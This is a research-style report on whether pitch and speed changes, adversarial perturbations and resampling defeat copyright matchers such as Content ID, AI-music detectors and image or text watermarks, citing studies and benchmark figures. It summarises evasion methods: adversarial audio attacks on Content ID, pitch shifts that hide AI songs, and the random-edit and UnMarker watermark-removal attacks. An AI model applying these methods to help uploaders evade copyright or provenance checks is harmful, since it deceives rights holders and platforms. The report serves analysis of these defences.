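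The new system, PeakNetFP, starts from the same kind of peaks but uses a small neural network trained on time-stretched music. With ten-second clips, it found the right track more than 98% of the time at tempos from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original, and more than 90% of the time from half to double tempo. So a matcher can largely handle time stretching if its developers have prepared for it.

PeakNetFP did much worse against changes it had not been trained on. *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions* (Araz, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) tested it and six other existing models on ten-second clips, using a database of about 116,000 tracks from official YouTube uploads. Each altered clip had a pitch shift, a time stretch, a speed change or none of these, chosen at random, and often had its tone and volume adjusted as well. PeakNetFP's hit rate fell from 95.9% on clean clips to 32.1%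 on altered ones. The most accurate model on clean clips, NMFP, fell from 97.4% to 48.8%.

NMFP handles changes of pitch and speed worse than its 48.8% recognition rate suggests, because about a quarter of the "altered" clips had neither change. If NMFP recognised those as reliably as clean clips, it recognised only about a third of the rest. But the alterations went as far as halving or doubling the speed, which is more than most uploaders would want to change a song.

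Araz and colleagues then trained their own model on different versions of the same songs, such as covers and live takes. It found 74.4% of the altered clips, far more than NMFP, but only 83.7% of the clean ones. The database contained several versions of many songs, and a model that has learned to ignore key and tempo is worse at telling them apart. Content ID made the same kind of mistake in the audit when it mistook one pianist's recording of Bach for another's. A platform that tunes its matcher to catch altered copies should therefore expect more claims that name the wrong recording.

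Time-stretching a clip can defeat older, Shazam-type matchers. In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tested one such matcher, Dejavu, an open-source program that stores pairs of peaks. It found 25% of clips after a time stretch and 12% after a time stretch and a pitch shift together. Their best neural matcher found 96% and 87%.

Dejavu also found 91% of clips after a pitch shift alone. This seems inconsistent with the arithmetic above, since a pitch shift changes two of the three numbers in every hash. Singh and colleagues do not explain the result. All eight systems they compared scored at least 89% on that test, so the pitch shifts may have been milder than the stated range of up to five semitones suggests.

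These hit rates all come from clips whose originals were in the database, so they don't measure how often a system falsely matches a clip whose original isn't there. PeakNetFP, for instance, always returns some track, whereas a copyright filter must be able to report no match.

### Sped-up songs on real platforms

People began testing YouTube's matcher soon after it appeared. Scott Smitelli started after YouTube took down a car commercial parody for using an unlicensed song, according to an account quoted in Coding Horror's *YouTube vs. Fair Use*. He uploaded 82 videos with altered versions of "I Know What Boys Like" by The Waitresses, and the EFF reported that the system generally found matches within minutes.

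Benedetto's *Analyzing YouTube's Audio Fingerprinter* (2009) describes tests of speed, pitch and background noise, but one of the most revealing results concerned which part of the song was left in. The matcher missed the song when its first 30 seconds were silent and caught it when only those 30 seconds remained, so it seems to have relied on the opening. This isn't evidence of how Content ID works today, but it shows how an outsider could discover a hidden weakness by trial and error, because YouTube revealed the outcome of every upload.

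By 2024, Audible Magic, which supplied YouTube's first audio fingerprinting, was selling a separate product, Broad Spectrum, for heavily altered music. The company wrote in *Speeding up…* (2024) that its standard system handles changes of "a few percent". It says some uploaders alter music to get past filters, but others have innocent reasons. For example, someone had raised a Weezer track by a semitone so that guitarists could play along without retuning.

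Altered music is common. *The state of modified audio* (Mills, 2024) reports that Pex, a company that sells matching technology, found changes of speed or pitch in 38.03% of the songs it identified on TikTok in 2023, up from 24.55% in 2022. Across more than 20 platforms, the share was about 19%. But Pex counted any change of at least 1% in speed or one cent in pitch. A cent is a hundredth of a semitone, so raising a 1,000 Hz tone by one cent would make it about 1,000.6 Hz. Hardly anyone would hear that difference, and it would be useless for hiding a song.

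A later Pex analysis, *Modified audio spotlight* (Petrovich, 2024), is more useful because it separates out the large changes. Pex found 783,305 altered copies of ten hit songs, of which nearly 100,000 (about 13%) differed from the original by 10% or more. Pex says other companies' matchers would miss all of those. This is a vendor's claim about its competitors, though it fits with Audible Magic's description of its own standard system.

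Even large changes are not always attempts at evasion, because many listeners like sped-up songs. Summer Walker released a sped-up album in 2022, and Billie Eilish and Sabrina Carpenter have released official sped-up or slowed-down versions of their songs, according to the BBC's *TikTokers are speeding up songs*. A teenager who posts a dance to a sped-up hit may not be thinking about copyright. The Pex figures measure how much altered music a matcher has to handle, but nobody has measured how much of it comes from people trying to avoid a claim.

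### Universal's lawsuit against Believe

On 4 November 2024, Universal Music Group (UMG) and two other music companies sued Believe, a French distributor that delivers recordings to streaming services, and its subsidiary TuneCore for at least $500 million. UMG's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2024) alleged that many of the infringing tracks Believe distributed were sped-up copies of hits, and that Believe knew such tracks were "more likely to evade the checks that digital music services use". Its examples include "Just Dance (sped up)" by "Llady gaga" and a remix by "Arriana Gramde".

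The uploaders can hardly have been trying to hide the copies from people, since anyone reading these names and titles would have spotted them at once. The plaintiffs used this in their complaint to argue that Believe had chosen not to look. If the tracks did get past anyone's checks, those checks presumably matched the sound and did not compare titles with those of well-known songs.

The complaint also contains some evidence that matching worked. It alleges that YouTube's Content ID system found certain recordings closely similar to the plaintiffs' own, but that Believe kept distributing them and they stayed up on other services. It also alleges that Believe used Content ID to claim ownership of Universal's recordings, so that Believe could collect money meant for Universal.

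Believe said that it strongly refuted the claims and would fight them. The parties asked for a pause in late December 2025 to negotiate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Ends Copyright Suit Against French Label Believe* (2026), and on 3 April 2026 they filed to dismiss all claims permanently. No court decided who was right. The parties have not disclosed the settlement's financial terms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Believe settle lawsuit that alleged ‘industrial-scale’ copyright infringement*. The case therefore documents what the labels alleged, but does not establish how many altered tracks escaped detection or whether Believe knew.

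### Changes calculated to defeat the matcher

Changing the speed alters the whole song, including parts the matcher ignores. In principle, an attacker who knows how the matcher works can do better by changing only what it depends on. Saadatpanah and colleagues tried this in a 2020 paper at ICML, a machine learning conference. They rebuilt a Shazam-type fingerprinter as a neural network, which let them calculate how a small change at each point in the recording would affect the fingerprint. They then adjusted the sound step by step to remove as many matching peaks as possible, while limiting how much any point in the waveform could change.

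The attack was very effective against the researchers' own copy. On a waveform scale of 0 to 1, a maximum change of 0.012 removed 90% of the hashes, and a maximum change of 0.038 removed 99%. The researchers describe these changes as unnoticeable. Removing 99% might still not always hide a song, since Wang found that the original algorithm could identify a track from 1 or 2% of its hashes.

Commercial systems were harder to fool because the researchers could not see inside them and had to hope that an attack on their own copy would also work on the real systems. They tried 30-second excerpts of Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok" on the recognition service AudioTag and on Content ID.

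| System | Change needed, calculated attack | Change needed, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Content ID | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The calculated changes were three to four times smaller than the random noise needed for the same effect, so the attack exploited something about how these systems work. But fooling Content ID took changes more than three times as large as fooling AudioTag, and the researchers call them "quite noticeable". The attack was a proof of concept, tested on two songs more than six years ago.

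Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, argued that Saadatpanah and colleagues' attack sounded bad because it limited the largest change to the waveform, which is a poor measure of how different a clip sounds. When 35 volunteers rated how different altered clips sounded from the originals, on a scale from 0 to 5, this measure had almost no correlation with their ratings (0.09, where 1 would mean that the two rank the clips identically). A model based on pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness reached 0.96, although its predictions were less accurate for new clips.

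They used that model to choose changes that listeners would tolerate. Their attack kept the original music and added quiet instrumental parts playing the same notes, which creates new peaks without spoiling the tune. They tested each method on YouTube with 240 clips of 30 seconds each. When 20% of the clips got through, the new attack had a predicted score of 1.64, which means good quality with quiet noise on the rating guide. At 80%, its score was 2.53, a noticeable difference with slight noise. The 2020 attack scored worse over the same range, from 2.70 to nearly 4. Listeners who did not know the song mostly noticed nothing clearly wrong.

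This is the strongest published evidence here that someone could evade Content ID with an acceptable loss of quality. But a whole song gives the matcher more chances to find a match than a 30-second clip does. If each 30-second passage had an 80% chance of going undetected, independently of the others, a three-minute song would go undetected only about 26% of the time (0.8^6).

Duan and colleagues also tried cruder methods, mixing in notes with randomly changed pitch or rhythm. Even when the result was very noisy, only 39% of the pitch versions and 55% of the rhythm versions evaded Content ID. These tests added notes to the original music, so they don't show how Content ID handles a song that somebody has simply sped up.

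A newer attack, described in *MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the passages that matter most to a recognition model with AI-generated audio that fits the surrounding music. Against CoverHunter, a model that identifies cover versions, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time when the attackers had full access to the model and 80.1% of the time when they could only submit audio and see the result. Listeners rated the altered music 4.0 and 3.6 out of 5, respectively. *MAIA* does not report a test on Content ID, and CoverHunter may be an easy target, since it did poorly even on clean audio in the benchmark by Araz and colleagues.

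Still, the result matters for the neural matchers that handle sped-up songs well. Saadatpanah and colleagues warned that neural networks are especially vulnerable to deliberate attacks, and they chose a hand-designed fingerprinter partly to show that even the older kind could fail. A company that replaces its peak matcher with a neural one may catch more sped-up songs but make the system easier for a skilled attacker to fool.

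### How much evasion costs and how long it lasts

In the tests on Content ID, changes that evaded matching usually reduced sound quality. How much this deters an uploader depends on why people are listening. Someone who wants a clean copy of an album will not put up with audible noise, but a song playing behind a video only has to be recognisable. Speeding up a song may involve no loss, because the audience prefers the altered version. Copies with changed speed or pitch accounted for 93% of the views that Pex found across all copies of Yeat's "Breathe".

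An evasion also has to last only as long as the upload makes money. For the pirated copy of *Lilo & Stitch*, a match a month after the film opened would have come too late. But someone who uploads an old song that earns a little every week needs the copy to stay undetected for years.

During those years the matcher can improve. The EFF reported that in the early YouTube tests, the system also checked videos uploaded before it was installed. A platform that keeps its reference files can likewise recheck old uploads after an upgrade, and an altered song that escaped the old matcher may then draw a claim. For this reason, Grosser (2015) made the degree of alteration adjustable in *Music Obfuscator*, an unfinished art project about how much a song must change to escape detection.

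Distributors can also check music before it reaches a platform, so the altered copies they catch never earn money there. On 2 April 2026, TikTok's distribution service SoundOn announced that it would screen uploads with a new tool from the recognition company ACRCloud. The tool is meant to find copyrighted tracks even after large changes of speed or pitch, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok’s distro service SoundOn cracks down on manipulated audio via ACRCloud partnership*. The part of the announcement that describes how the tool works includes no error rate, so the tool's effect on evasion is still unknown.

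## Do pitch and speed changes defeat AI music detectors?

Changing a song's pitch or speed defeats some AI music detectors almost completely, for much the same reason that it defeats older copyright matchers. Both rely on energy appearing at particular frequencies, and the change moves it elsewhere. Such changes have little effect on other detectors, but most of those also label a great deal of human music as machine-made.

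### The peaks a generator leaves behind

An AI music generator usually first generates a song in compressed form, with far fewer numbers per second than an audio file needs. A decoder then expands it into sound through a series of upsampling layers. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the streaming service Deezer, showed that these layers leave traces a detector can find.

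The usual upsampling layer, a transposed convolution, first inserts zeros between the values it receives, then fills in the gaps with a short filter learned in training. To produce eight times as many values, for example, it puts seven zeros after each one. Inserting the zeros also repeats the signal's spectrum at higher frequencies. If the signal had 150 values per second, whatever it contained at 0 Hz now also appears at 150 Hz, 300 Hz, 450 Hz and so on. The 0 Hz component is the signal's average level, which tends to be large inside a neural network because the layers add constants to their output. The spectrum of the finished audio therefore has a row of small, evenly spaced peaks. The filter rarely removes them, since it often has only three to seven weights and can reshape the spectrum only in broad curves.

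Encodec, an audio compressor whose decoder several music generators use, has four such layers. They multiply the number of values by 8, 5, 4 and 2, a total factor of 320. For audio with 48,000 samples per second, the compressed signal has 48,000 ÷ 320 = 150 values per second. Peaks can therefore occur at 161 frequencies, the multiples of 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz, which is the highest frequency such a file can hold.

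Where the peaks fall depends on the network's design, not on what it has learned. To check this, the researchers trained another compressor, DAC, four times, once on each of two music collections and twice on a third with different random starting values. The peaks varied slightly in height but stayed in the same positions.

The detector averages the spectrum over the length of a track, which blurs the melody but keeps anything constant. It then subtracts the smooth background and looks for peaks in a high band, such as 5,000 to 16,000 Hz. A simple statistical model gives positive weights to the frequencies where AI-generated tracks should have peaks. In a test on Suno and Udio, two commercial services that make songs from text prompts, the detector caught every track from the versions it had trained on and wrongly flagged 0.03% of human tracks.

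Like a Shazam-type matcher, the detector relies on peaks, but its peaks come from the machine that made the song rather than from the song itself, so it can flag a song that nobody has heard before. Both kinds of peaks move when the speed changes. If someone plays an Encodec song 6% faster, the spacing between its peaks grows from 150 to 159 Hz. Only two of the 69 possible peaks between 5,000 and 16,000 Hz, at 7,950 and 15,900 Hz, still fall on a multiple of 150, so the detector finds almost nothing at the frequencies it has learned. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues predicted this failure but left testing it for later.

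### How near-perfect detection collapsed

Three of the same researchers had already seen something similar in an earlier detector. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) passed each of 25,000 human recordings through four kinds of decoder, using nine settings in total. Each artificial track had the same music and file quality as a human recording, so the classifier had little to learn except the decoder's traces. It reached 99.8% accuracy and also recognised 99.9% of snippets from MusicGen, which generates new music from text.

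They then altered the tracks, partly because social media users already change pitch and tempo to escape copyright matching. The classifier's training data included none of these alterations. The table shows the range of results across the decoder settings.

| Alteration | Encodec and DAC tracks caught | GriffinMel and Musika tracks caught | Human tracks correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3–100% | 99.8–100% | 99.7% |
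| Tempo changed by up to 20% | 72.5–84.4% | 72.2–83.4% | 99.4% |
| Pitch changed by up to 2 semitones | 1.1–3.1% | 96.4–99.3% | 99.4% |
| White noise added | 23.0–58.0% | 11.9–19.5% | 99.9% |
| Re-encoded as low-quality AAC | 0.8–12.7% | 26.7–56.9% | 99.7% |

A pitch shift hid nearly all the Encodec and DAC tracks from the detector, while a tempo change alone impaired detection much less. This fits the explanation based on peaks, because a tempo change doesn't alter frequencies. A Shazam-type matcher also stores the time between peaks, so both changes impair it. The detector still identified GriffinMel and Musika tracks after the pitch shift. Those two decoders work through spectrograms and may leave different kinds of traces, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

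Re-encoding hurt detection as much as pitch shifting did, or more for some decoders. People compress audio to save space or put it in a video, so an AI song could lose its traces without anyone intending to hide them.

The detector still classified human tracks correctly more than 99% of the time after every alteration. The researchers concluded that the classifier checks for traces of particular decoders and labels everything else human. It would therefore rarely have flagged someone's own sped-up song as AI, but someone hiding an AI song could have evaded it easily. The overall accuracy of 66.6% after a pitch shift hides this difference because it is the average of about 34% for AI tracks and 99% for human ones.

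Training the classifier further on altered tracks brought its accuracy back up. But the researchers warned that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method", and compared detectors to antivirus software that needs constant updates.

In *The AI Music Arms Race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) compared their own detectors with an open-source system and a commercial one. They used 20,000 songs released by users of Suno and Udio, along with 10,000 human ones. Resampling the audio to 22.05 kHz, half the usual rate, easily fooled the commercial system. This changes neither pitch nor speed, but a file can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so resampling removes everything above about 11,000 Hz, including any traces of AI generation there.

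### A detector that ignores changes of speed

Matchers can cope with speed changes by using a logarithmic frequency axis, on which speeding up a song shifts its pattern of peaks without changing the pattern. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, applied the same idea to the traces AI generators leave. Their detector learns one template of the peaks, slides it along the axis and uses the best match.

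The position of the best match also shows how much someone changed the speed. Playing a recording at α times its original speed turns *s*(*t*) into *s*(α*t*). A tone sin(2π*ft*) becomes sin(2πα*ft*), so its frequency changes from *f* to α*f*, and the pattern moves up the axis by log α if α is greater than 1. (Dugelay and colleagues give the factor as 1/α, which is inverted, but the error doesn't affect the method because the template slides in both directions.) On songs from Suno v5, the detector's speed estimate was off by only 0.0004 on average.

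They report accuracy mainly with two measures, F1 and AUC. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tracks that really are AI-made, with recall, the share of AI tracks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 reaches 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect, and it is low if either one is low. AUC is the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI track gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human track, so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the score at which the detector starts flagging tracks.

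The researchers trained and tested both their detector and their own version of the 2025 method on 5,000 Suno v5 songs and 5,000 human recordings. The altered tracks ran at 0.7 to 1.4 times their original speed.

| Training tracks | Test tracks | F1, 2025 method | F1, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | 0.675 | 0.986 |

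When trained without altered tracks, the 2025 method caught fewer than 1% of AI songs that had been sped up or slowed down. Training it on altered tracks raised that to about 60%, but nearly a quarter of the tracks it flagged were made by humans. The new method caught about 98%, and about 1% of the tracks it flagged were made by humans. So changing an AI song's speed, the simplest alteration an uploader can make, now rarely hides it from this detector, provided the detector covers the generator that made the song.

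Pitch shifting remained a problem. On pitch-shifted Suno v5 songs, the new method's F1 was only 0.279, although its AUC was 0.963. Almost every track it flagged was AI-generated (precision was 0.987), but these figures imply a recall of about 0.16, so it missed about 84% of the AI songs.

Both figures can be true because pitch shifting lowered the scores of AI songs but left most of them above the scores of human songs. Suppose human tracks score between 0.02 and 0.10, pitch-shifted AI songs score between 0.08 and 0.60, and the detector flags anything above 0.50. AUC is high because nearly every AI song outscores nearly every human one, but recall and F1 are low because few AI songs reach 0.50. The sliding template can handle the way pitch shifting moves the peaks. The scores fall because pitch shifting normally also includes a time-stretching step, which changes the strength of the peaks.

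Dugelay and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold or training on pitch-shifted songs, but they don't report trying either. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms. If the pitch-shifted test set was half human, like the rest of their data, the detector was already flagging about 2 human tracks in 1,000 while catching only 16% of AI songs. A platform that can tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000 human tracks would have to raise the threshold, and would catch even fewer AI songs.

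### Robust detectors that flag human music

Another way to deal with altered songs is to use a detector that depends less on the positions of peaks. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) compared 11 detectors on a collection of 361,166 tracks, which includes human music and the output of ten generators. They trained nine of the detectors on part of the collection, including the method Deezer's researchers published in 2025, and used two commercial detectors as they were. The training tracks included no altered versions.

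One test shifted the pitch of AI songs by one or two semitones and changed their speed by 10%. Another ran the nine detectors on 8,672 recordings uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. Today's music generators did not exist then, so any flag on those recordings is a false alarm.

| Detector | Unaltered AI tracks missed | AI tracks missed after pitch and speed changes | Unfamiliar human tracks flagged |
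|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 2.8% | 93.6% | 5.6% |
| AST | 0.0% | 4.2% | 20.2% |
| M5 | 1.4% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| Q-SVM | 34.7% | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 17.0% | 56.5% |
| ViT | 0.3% | 19.9% | 59.3% |
| SpecTTTra | 0.5% | 16.7% | 60.3% |
| RawNet2 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 60.4% |
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0% | 11.3% | 71.6% |

Deezer's published method failed on tracks with altered pitch or speed, as the theory predicts, but AST, a neural network that treats a spectrogram as a picture, missed only 4.2% of them. Pitch and speed changes therefore don't defeat AI music detectors in general. However, AST missed 24.9% of AI tracks after ordinary MP3 compression, which most of the other neural detectors handled easily.

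The errors on unfamiliar human recordings, shown in the last column, are a bigger concern. AST classified only 79.8% of these recordings correctly, and six of the nine detectors classified less than 60% correctly. Deezer's method, which was the most sensitive to pitch changes, classified 94.4% correctly. Yet AST and ResNet18+Spec had flagged almost no human music as AI when the test tracks came from the same sources as the training tracks. They had probably learned to recognise the human recordings in that collection, perhaps by their age or encoding, and so misclassified other human music as AI.

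This also casts doubt on the low miss rates. If a detector tends to label anything unfamiliar as AI-made, it will flag pitch-shifted AI songs because they sound unfamiliar. Pitch-shifting human songs too and counting how many the detector flags would test for this, but the benchmark altered only AI tracks. A detector that labeled every altered song AI-made would have had a perfect score in the third column. Sped-up human songs are common, so a platform would need to know how often AST flags them before using it.

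Deezer's method has the opposite tendency, because it labels a track "human" unless it finds positive evidence of a generator. Liu, Meerza and colleagues suggest that its good result on human music may partly reflect this bias. Their main tests used only ten seconds of each track, which is a disadvantage for Deezer's method because it averages over time. With 30 seconds, its false alarm rate on familiar human music fell from 2.0% to 0.7%.

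Even the lowest of these false positive rates on unfamiliar human music would be hard for a large platform to accept. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). If about 90,000 human tracks arrived on the same day, then at the rates in the table, Deezer's published method would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them and AST about 18,000. New releases may cause fewer errors than old uploads to the Free Music Archive, but the rate would have to be far lower before a platform could act on every flag automatically. Dugelay and colleagues recommend treating a detector's score as one piece of evidence for a human reviewer, because a false accusation can do a musician lasting financial harm.

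The benchmark also included changes calculated to fool a detector, like those that Saadatpanah and colleagues devised for copyright matchers. Liu, Meerza and colleagues calculated the changes using M5 and RawNet2, which then missed 92.4% and 88.1% of the altered tracks. The five neural detectors that analyse spectrograms missed only about 10%. Content ID was also harder to fool with changes calculated on a different system. So an attacker who can't examine a platform's detector will probably get less from a calculated attack than the M5 and RawNet2 figures suggest. Against Deezer's published method, a plain pitch change worked much better than a calculated attack.

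### Unfamiliar generators and mixed recordings

An uploader can also avoid a detector by using a generator that wasn't in the detector's training data. Liu, Meerza and colleagues tested this by leaving out one generator at a time. When each was left out, Deezer's published method missed 97.3% of unaltered tracks from Google's Lyria RealTime, 96.6% from Riffusion and 92.7% from Stable Audio Open, but only 0.5% from MAGNeT.

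They suggest that some generators resemble each other because their developers trained them on the same music. For Deezer's method, a shared decoder is a better explanation. MAGNeT and MusicGen both use Encodec, so a detector trained on one can recognize the peaks of the other, and the experiment with DAC showed that changing the training music doesn't move the peaks. AST and ResNet18+Spec did much better, missing at most 7.4% of tracks from any unfamiliar generator. But they also often flagged unfamiliar human music, so this result may have the same explanation as their success with altered tracks.

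Detectors can also perform worse on new versions of the same service. After training on Suno v3.5, the 2025 method caught 99.9% of songs from Suno v2, but it caught only 39.8% from a version of Udio it hadn't been trained on. Its developers suspect that Udio had changed its decoder. When Dugelay and colleagues tested SpecTTTra without retraining it, its F1 was 0.965 on Suno v3.5 and only 0.360 on the newer v5. MUSEBENCH has no Suno tracks newer than v3.5, so its figures may overstate how well detectors work on current songs.

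Copyright matching has an easier version of this problem, because a label releasing a new song can supply a reference file and the matcher works as before. When a company releases a generator with a new decoder, somebody has to collect examples and retrain the detector. Retraining can be quick (Dugelay and colleagues' detector takes less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card), but until it happens the detector may miss songs from the new generator. Developers also have a reason to remove the peaks even if they don't care about detection, because strong enough peaks are audible as a hiss.

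Detectors can also miss recordings that combine human and AI work. For MUSEBENCH, researchers gave a generator human tracks and suggestions from professional musicians, and it produced remixes. Deezer's method missed 36.8% of the remixes and SpecTTTra 33.6%, while AST missed 4.8% and ResNet18+Spec none. The generator produced all the sound in these remixes, so detectors had more to find than they would if a singer recorded over an AI-generated bass line. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) compared the average spectra of real and AI-generated parts below 5,000 Hz and found essentially no difference for bass and very subtle differences for vocals. Guitar was easier to tell apart. The comparison leaves out the higher frequencies that Deezer's method normally uses, and those may still reveal AI-generated bass.

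It isn't obvious what the right label for such a song would be. A yes-or-no label can mislead, as Meta's "Made with AI" label did on retouched photographs. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin point out that their classifier's score isn't a percentage of AI content, so displaying it wouldn't solve the problem.

Speech over music is another obstacle for AI detectors. Wang's tests with pub noise showed that a copyright matcher can often identify a song behind conversation. But *AI-generated music detection in broadcast monitoring* (Lopez-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues, 2026) found that existing AI detectors fail on the short, partly masked excerpts typical of television. A detector that works on a streaming service, where tracks are complete and clean, may therefore do badly on YouTube videos with music in the background.

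### What the companies say about their own detectors

IRCAM, the French music research institute, advertises 99% accuracy and less than 1% false positives for its commercial detector, Ircam Amplify. In MUSEBENCH, the detector missed 28.9% of unaltered AI tracks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of human ones. Its miss rate on unaltered tracks was zero for Suno, 30.4% for Udio and 93.2% for Riffusion, an early open model from 2022. The advertised accuracy may therefore be close to the truth for unaltered songs from Suno.

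The detector Ircam Amplify missed 42.1% of AI tracks across all generators after pitch and speed changes. Dugelay and colleagues identify it as the commercial system that Cros Vila and colleagues defeated by resampling.

Deezer (2026) reports that its own detector is 99.8% accurate on fully AI-generated music and estimates that it misses about 2 AI tracks in 1,000. Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a page for business customers, gives a false positive rate below 0.01%, which would mean fewer than 9 wrong flags on 90,000 human tracks. The announcement of the 99.8% figure doesn't describe the test tracks or report separate results for altered audio.

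The 93.6% miss rate in MUSEBENCH doesn't contradict these claims, because it is for the published method, not necessarily the system Deezer now runs. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-Music Detection*, the page that accompanies their code, that the method is one component of Deezer's tool, which has several further layers and can produce significantly different results. Deezer may well have fixed the weakness to pitch changes, since its researchers documented it and helped develop the partial repair, but it has not published a test showing this.

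Wendel writes that the tool has become better at catching music from generators Deezer has no examples of, and that it had detected more than 42 million AI tracks by August 2026. Like YouTube's count of claims, this total leaves out whatever the system missed. Deezer already keeps flagged tracks out of its recommendations, and before the end of 2026 it plans to let listeners exclude them from search results too. If Deezer flags a musician's work by mistake, listeners who use that setting won't see it in recommendations or search results.

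## Can watermarks and signed metadata be removed or forged?

AI music detectors depend on traces that a generator leaves by accident, and the next version of the generator may not leave them. A watermark is a trace that developers add on purpose, so they can put it where ordinary editing won't destroy it and work out in advance how often the detector will raise a false alarm. Researchers have still removed many published watermarks and copied some of them onto unwatermarked pictures. Signed metadata is hard to forge without a signer's secret key, but a screenshot of the picture won't contain it.

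### How a detector decides that a mark is present

An image generator can hide the same 100 bits in every picture it makes. *SpreadMark* (2026) does this by turning each bit into a faint pseudo-random pattern that covers the whole picture, so damage in one corner weakens every bit slightly instead of wiping some out. The detector recovers the bits by comparing the picture with the known patterns.

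It reads 100 bits from an unmarked picture too, because every comparison gives some answer. About half of those will agree with the mark by chance, as coin tosses would. The operator therefore has to choose how many bits must agree before the detector reports a mark. With a threshold of 70, the chance that an unmarked picture passes is

P = Σ C(100, *k*) ÷ 2^100, for *k* from 70 to 100, ≈ 0.00004

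or about 4 in 100,000.

In an unaltered marked picture, nearly all the bits agree. Editing changes some of them. If each bit then has only a 60% chance of agreeing, 60 of the 100 bits will agree on average, and at least 70 will agree only about 2.5% of the time.

| Bits that must agree | Unmarked pictures flagged | Marked pictures detected, 75% chance per bit | Marked pictures detected, 60% chance per bit |
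|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.8% | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 65 | 0.18% | 99% | 18% |
| 70 | 0.004% | 90% | 2.5% |

Even when only 60% of the bits are correct, some of the signal remains. An investigator with ten such pictures from the same account could pool their 1,000 bits and require 563 to match, which a platform that checks one upload at a time can't do. That keeps the false alarm rate at about 4 in 100,000 and finds the mark about 99% of the time. These figures assume that bit errors are independent, which real edits don't guarantee.

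Reading an identifier out of a watermark is harder than detecting the mark. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein note in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) that the error-correcting codes in two common schemes fail when fewer than about 90% of the bits are right. If 75% are right, a detector with a 70% threshold would still find most marks, but nobody could recover the identifiers needed to look up a fuller record.

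### The argument that no watermark can resist removal

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that a sufficiently capable attacker can remove any watermark without clearly lowering the quality of the content. This rules out what they call strong watermarks, which nobody with realistic computing power could remove without such a loss. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a few words.

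A watermark detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt. If a student asks a chatbot for an essay on the causes of the First World War, a vast number of possible essays would earn the same grade, and the detector must treat nearly all of them as unmarked. The student can reach one without knowing which they are, by making a small random change to the marked essay, keeping the change if the essay is no worse, and repeating. After enough changes, the essay no longer depends on the watermark's secret key, so the detector flags it only as often as it would flag any unmarked essay.

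The argument assumes that the attacker can judge quality, and that small random changes preserve quality often enough for the attacker to get from one good answer to most others. Zhang and colleagues think both assumptions usually hold, because checking an essay is generally no harder than writing one, and a much weaker open model can suggest the changes. The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one right answer, such as a set of equations to solve, but then the answer can't be varied to carry a watermark either.

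They tested the attack on three text watermarks. One of these, KGW, makes a model slightly favour words from a secret list, and the detector counts how many listed words appear. If the list covers half the vocabulary, a text of *n* words with *g* listed ones gets the score

z = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ √(*n*/4)

which is the number of standard deviations above chance. The attack cut the average score from 6.2 to 1.6. In a 200-word text, this would mean going from about 144 listed words to about 112, when chance alone gives 100. The other two scores fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the originals, by less than 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

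The theorem does not establish how many changes a particular text or picture needs, or how much computing they take. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) ran an image version of the attack that regenerated small patches 50 times per picture, which was so slow that they used it on only part of their collection. In one test it removed the mark from all 150 marked pictures, but only 64 stayed as similar to the original as the researchers required. All 150 removals could still count as successes under the theorem, because the result has to be as good as the original but can look different. But someone faking a photograph of a politician taking a bribe needs the politician and the money to stay recognisable.

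Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can still add to the money or effort that cheating and misinformation require. For text, they may add little. *Look It Up* (2026) points out that an attacker who can rewrite a text well can often generate a new one without a watermark.

### Removing marks from images

The best-known practical attack on image watermarks works without access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner reasoned that a mark has to work in any picture and survive cropping and compression, so it can't depend on particular pixels and must lie in the overall strength of the picture's fine or coarse detail. Their program disturbs that detail as much as it can without visible damage. It weakened all seven schemes they tried and cut the detection rate for the most resistant one to 43%.

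One of the marks they attacked with UnMarker was SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that the attack worked more than half the time on marks including SynthID. DeepMind has published a much better result for a version of the image mark meant for outside partners. Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) reports that the detector found 99.72% of marks under the worst of the alterations tested, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the next best method found 83.37%. The two tests used different versions of SynthID and probably very different alterations, so neither shows how well today's SynthID would withstand UnMarker.

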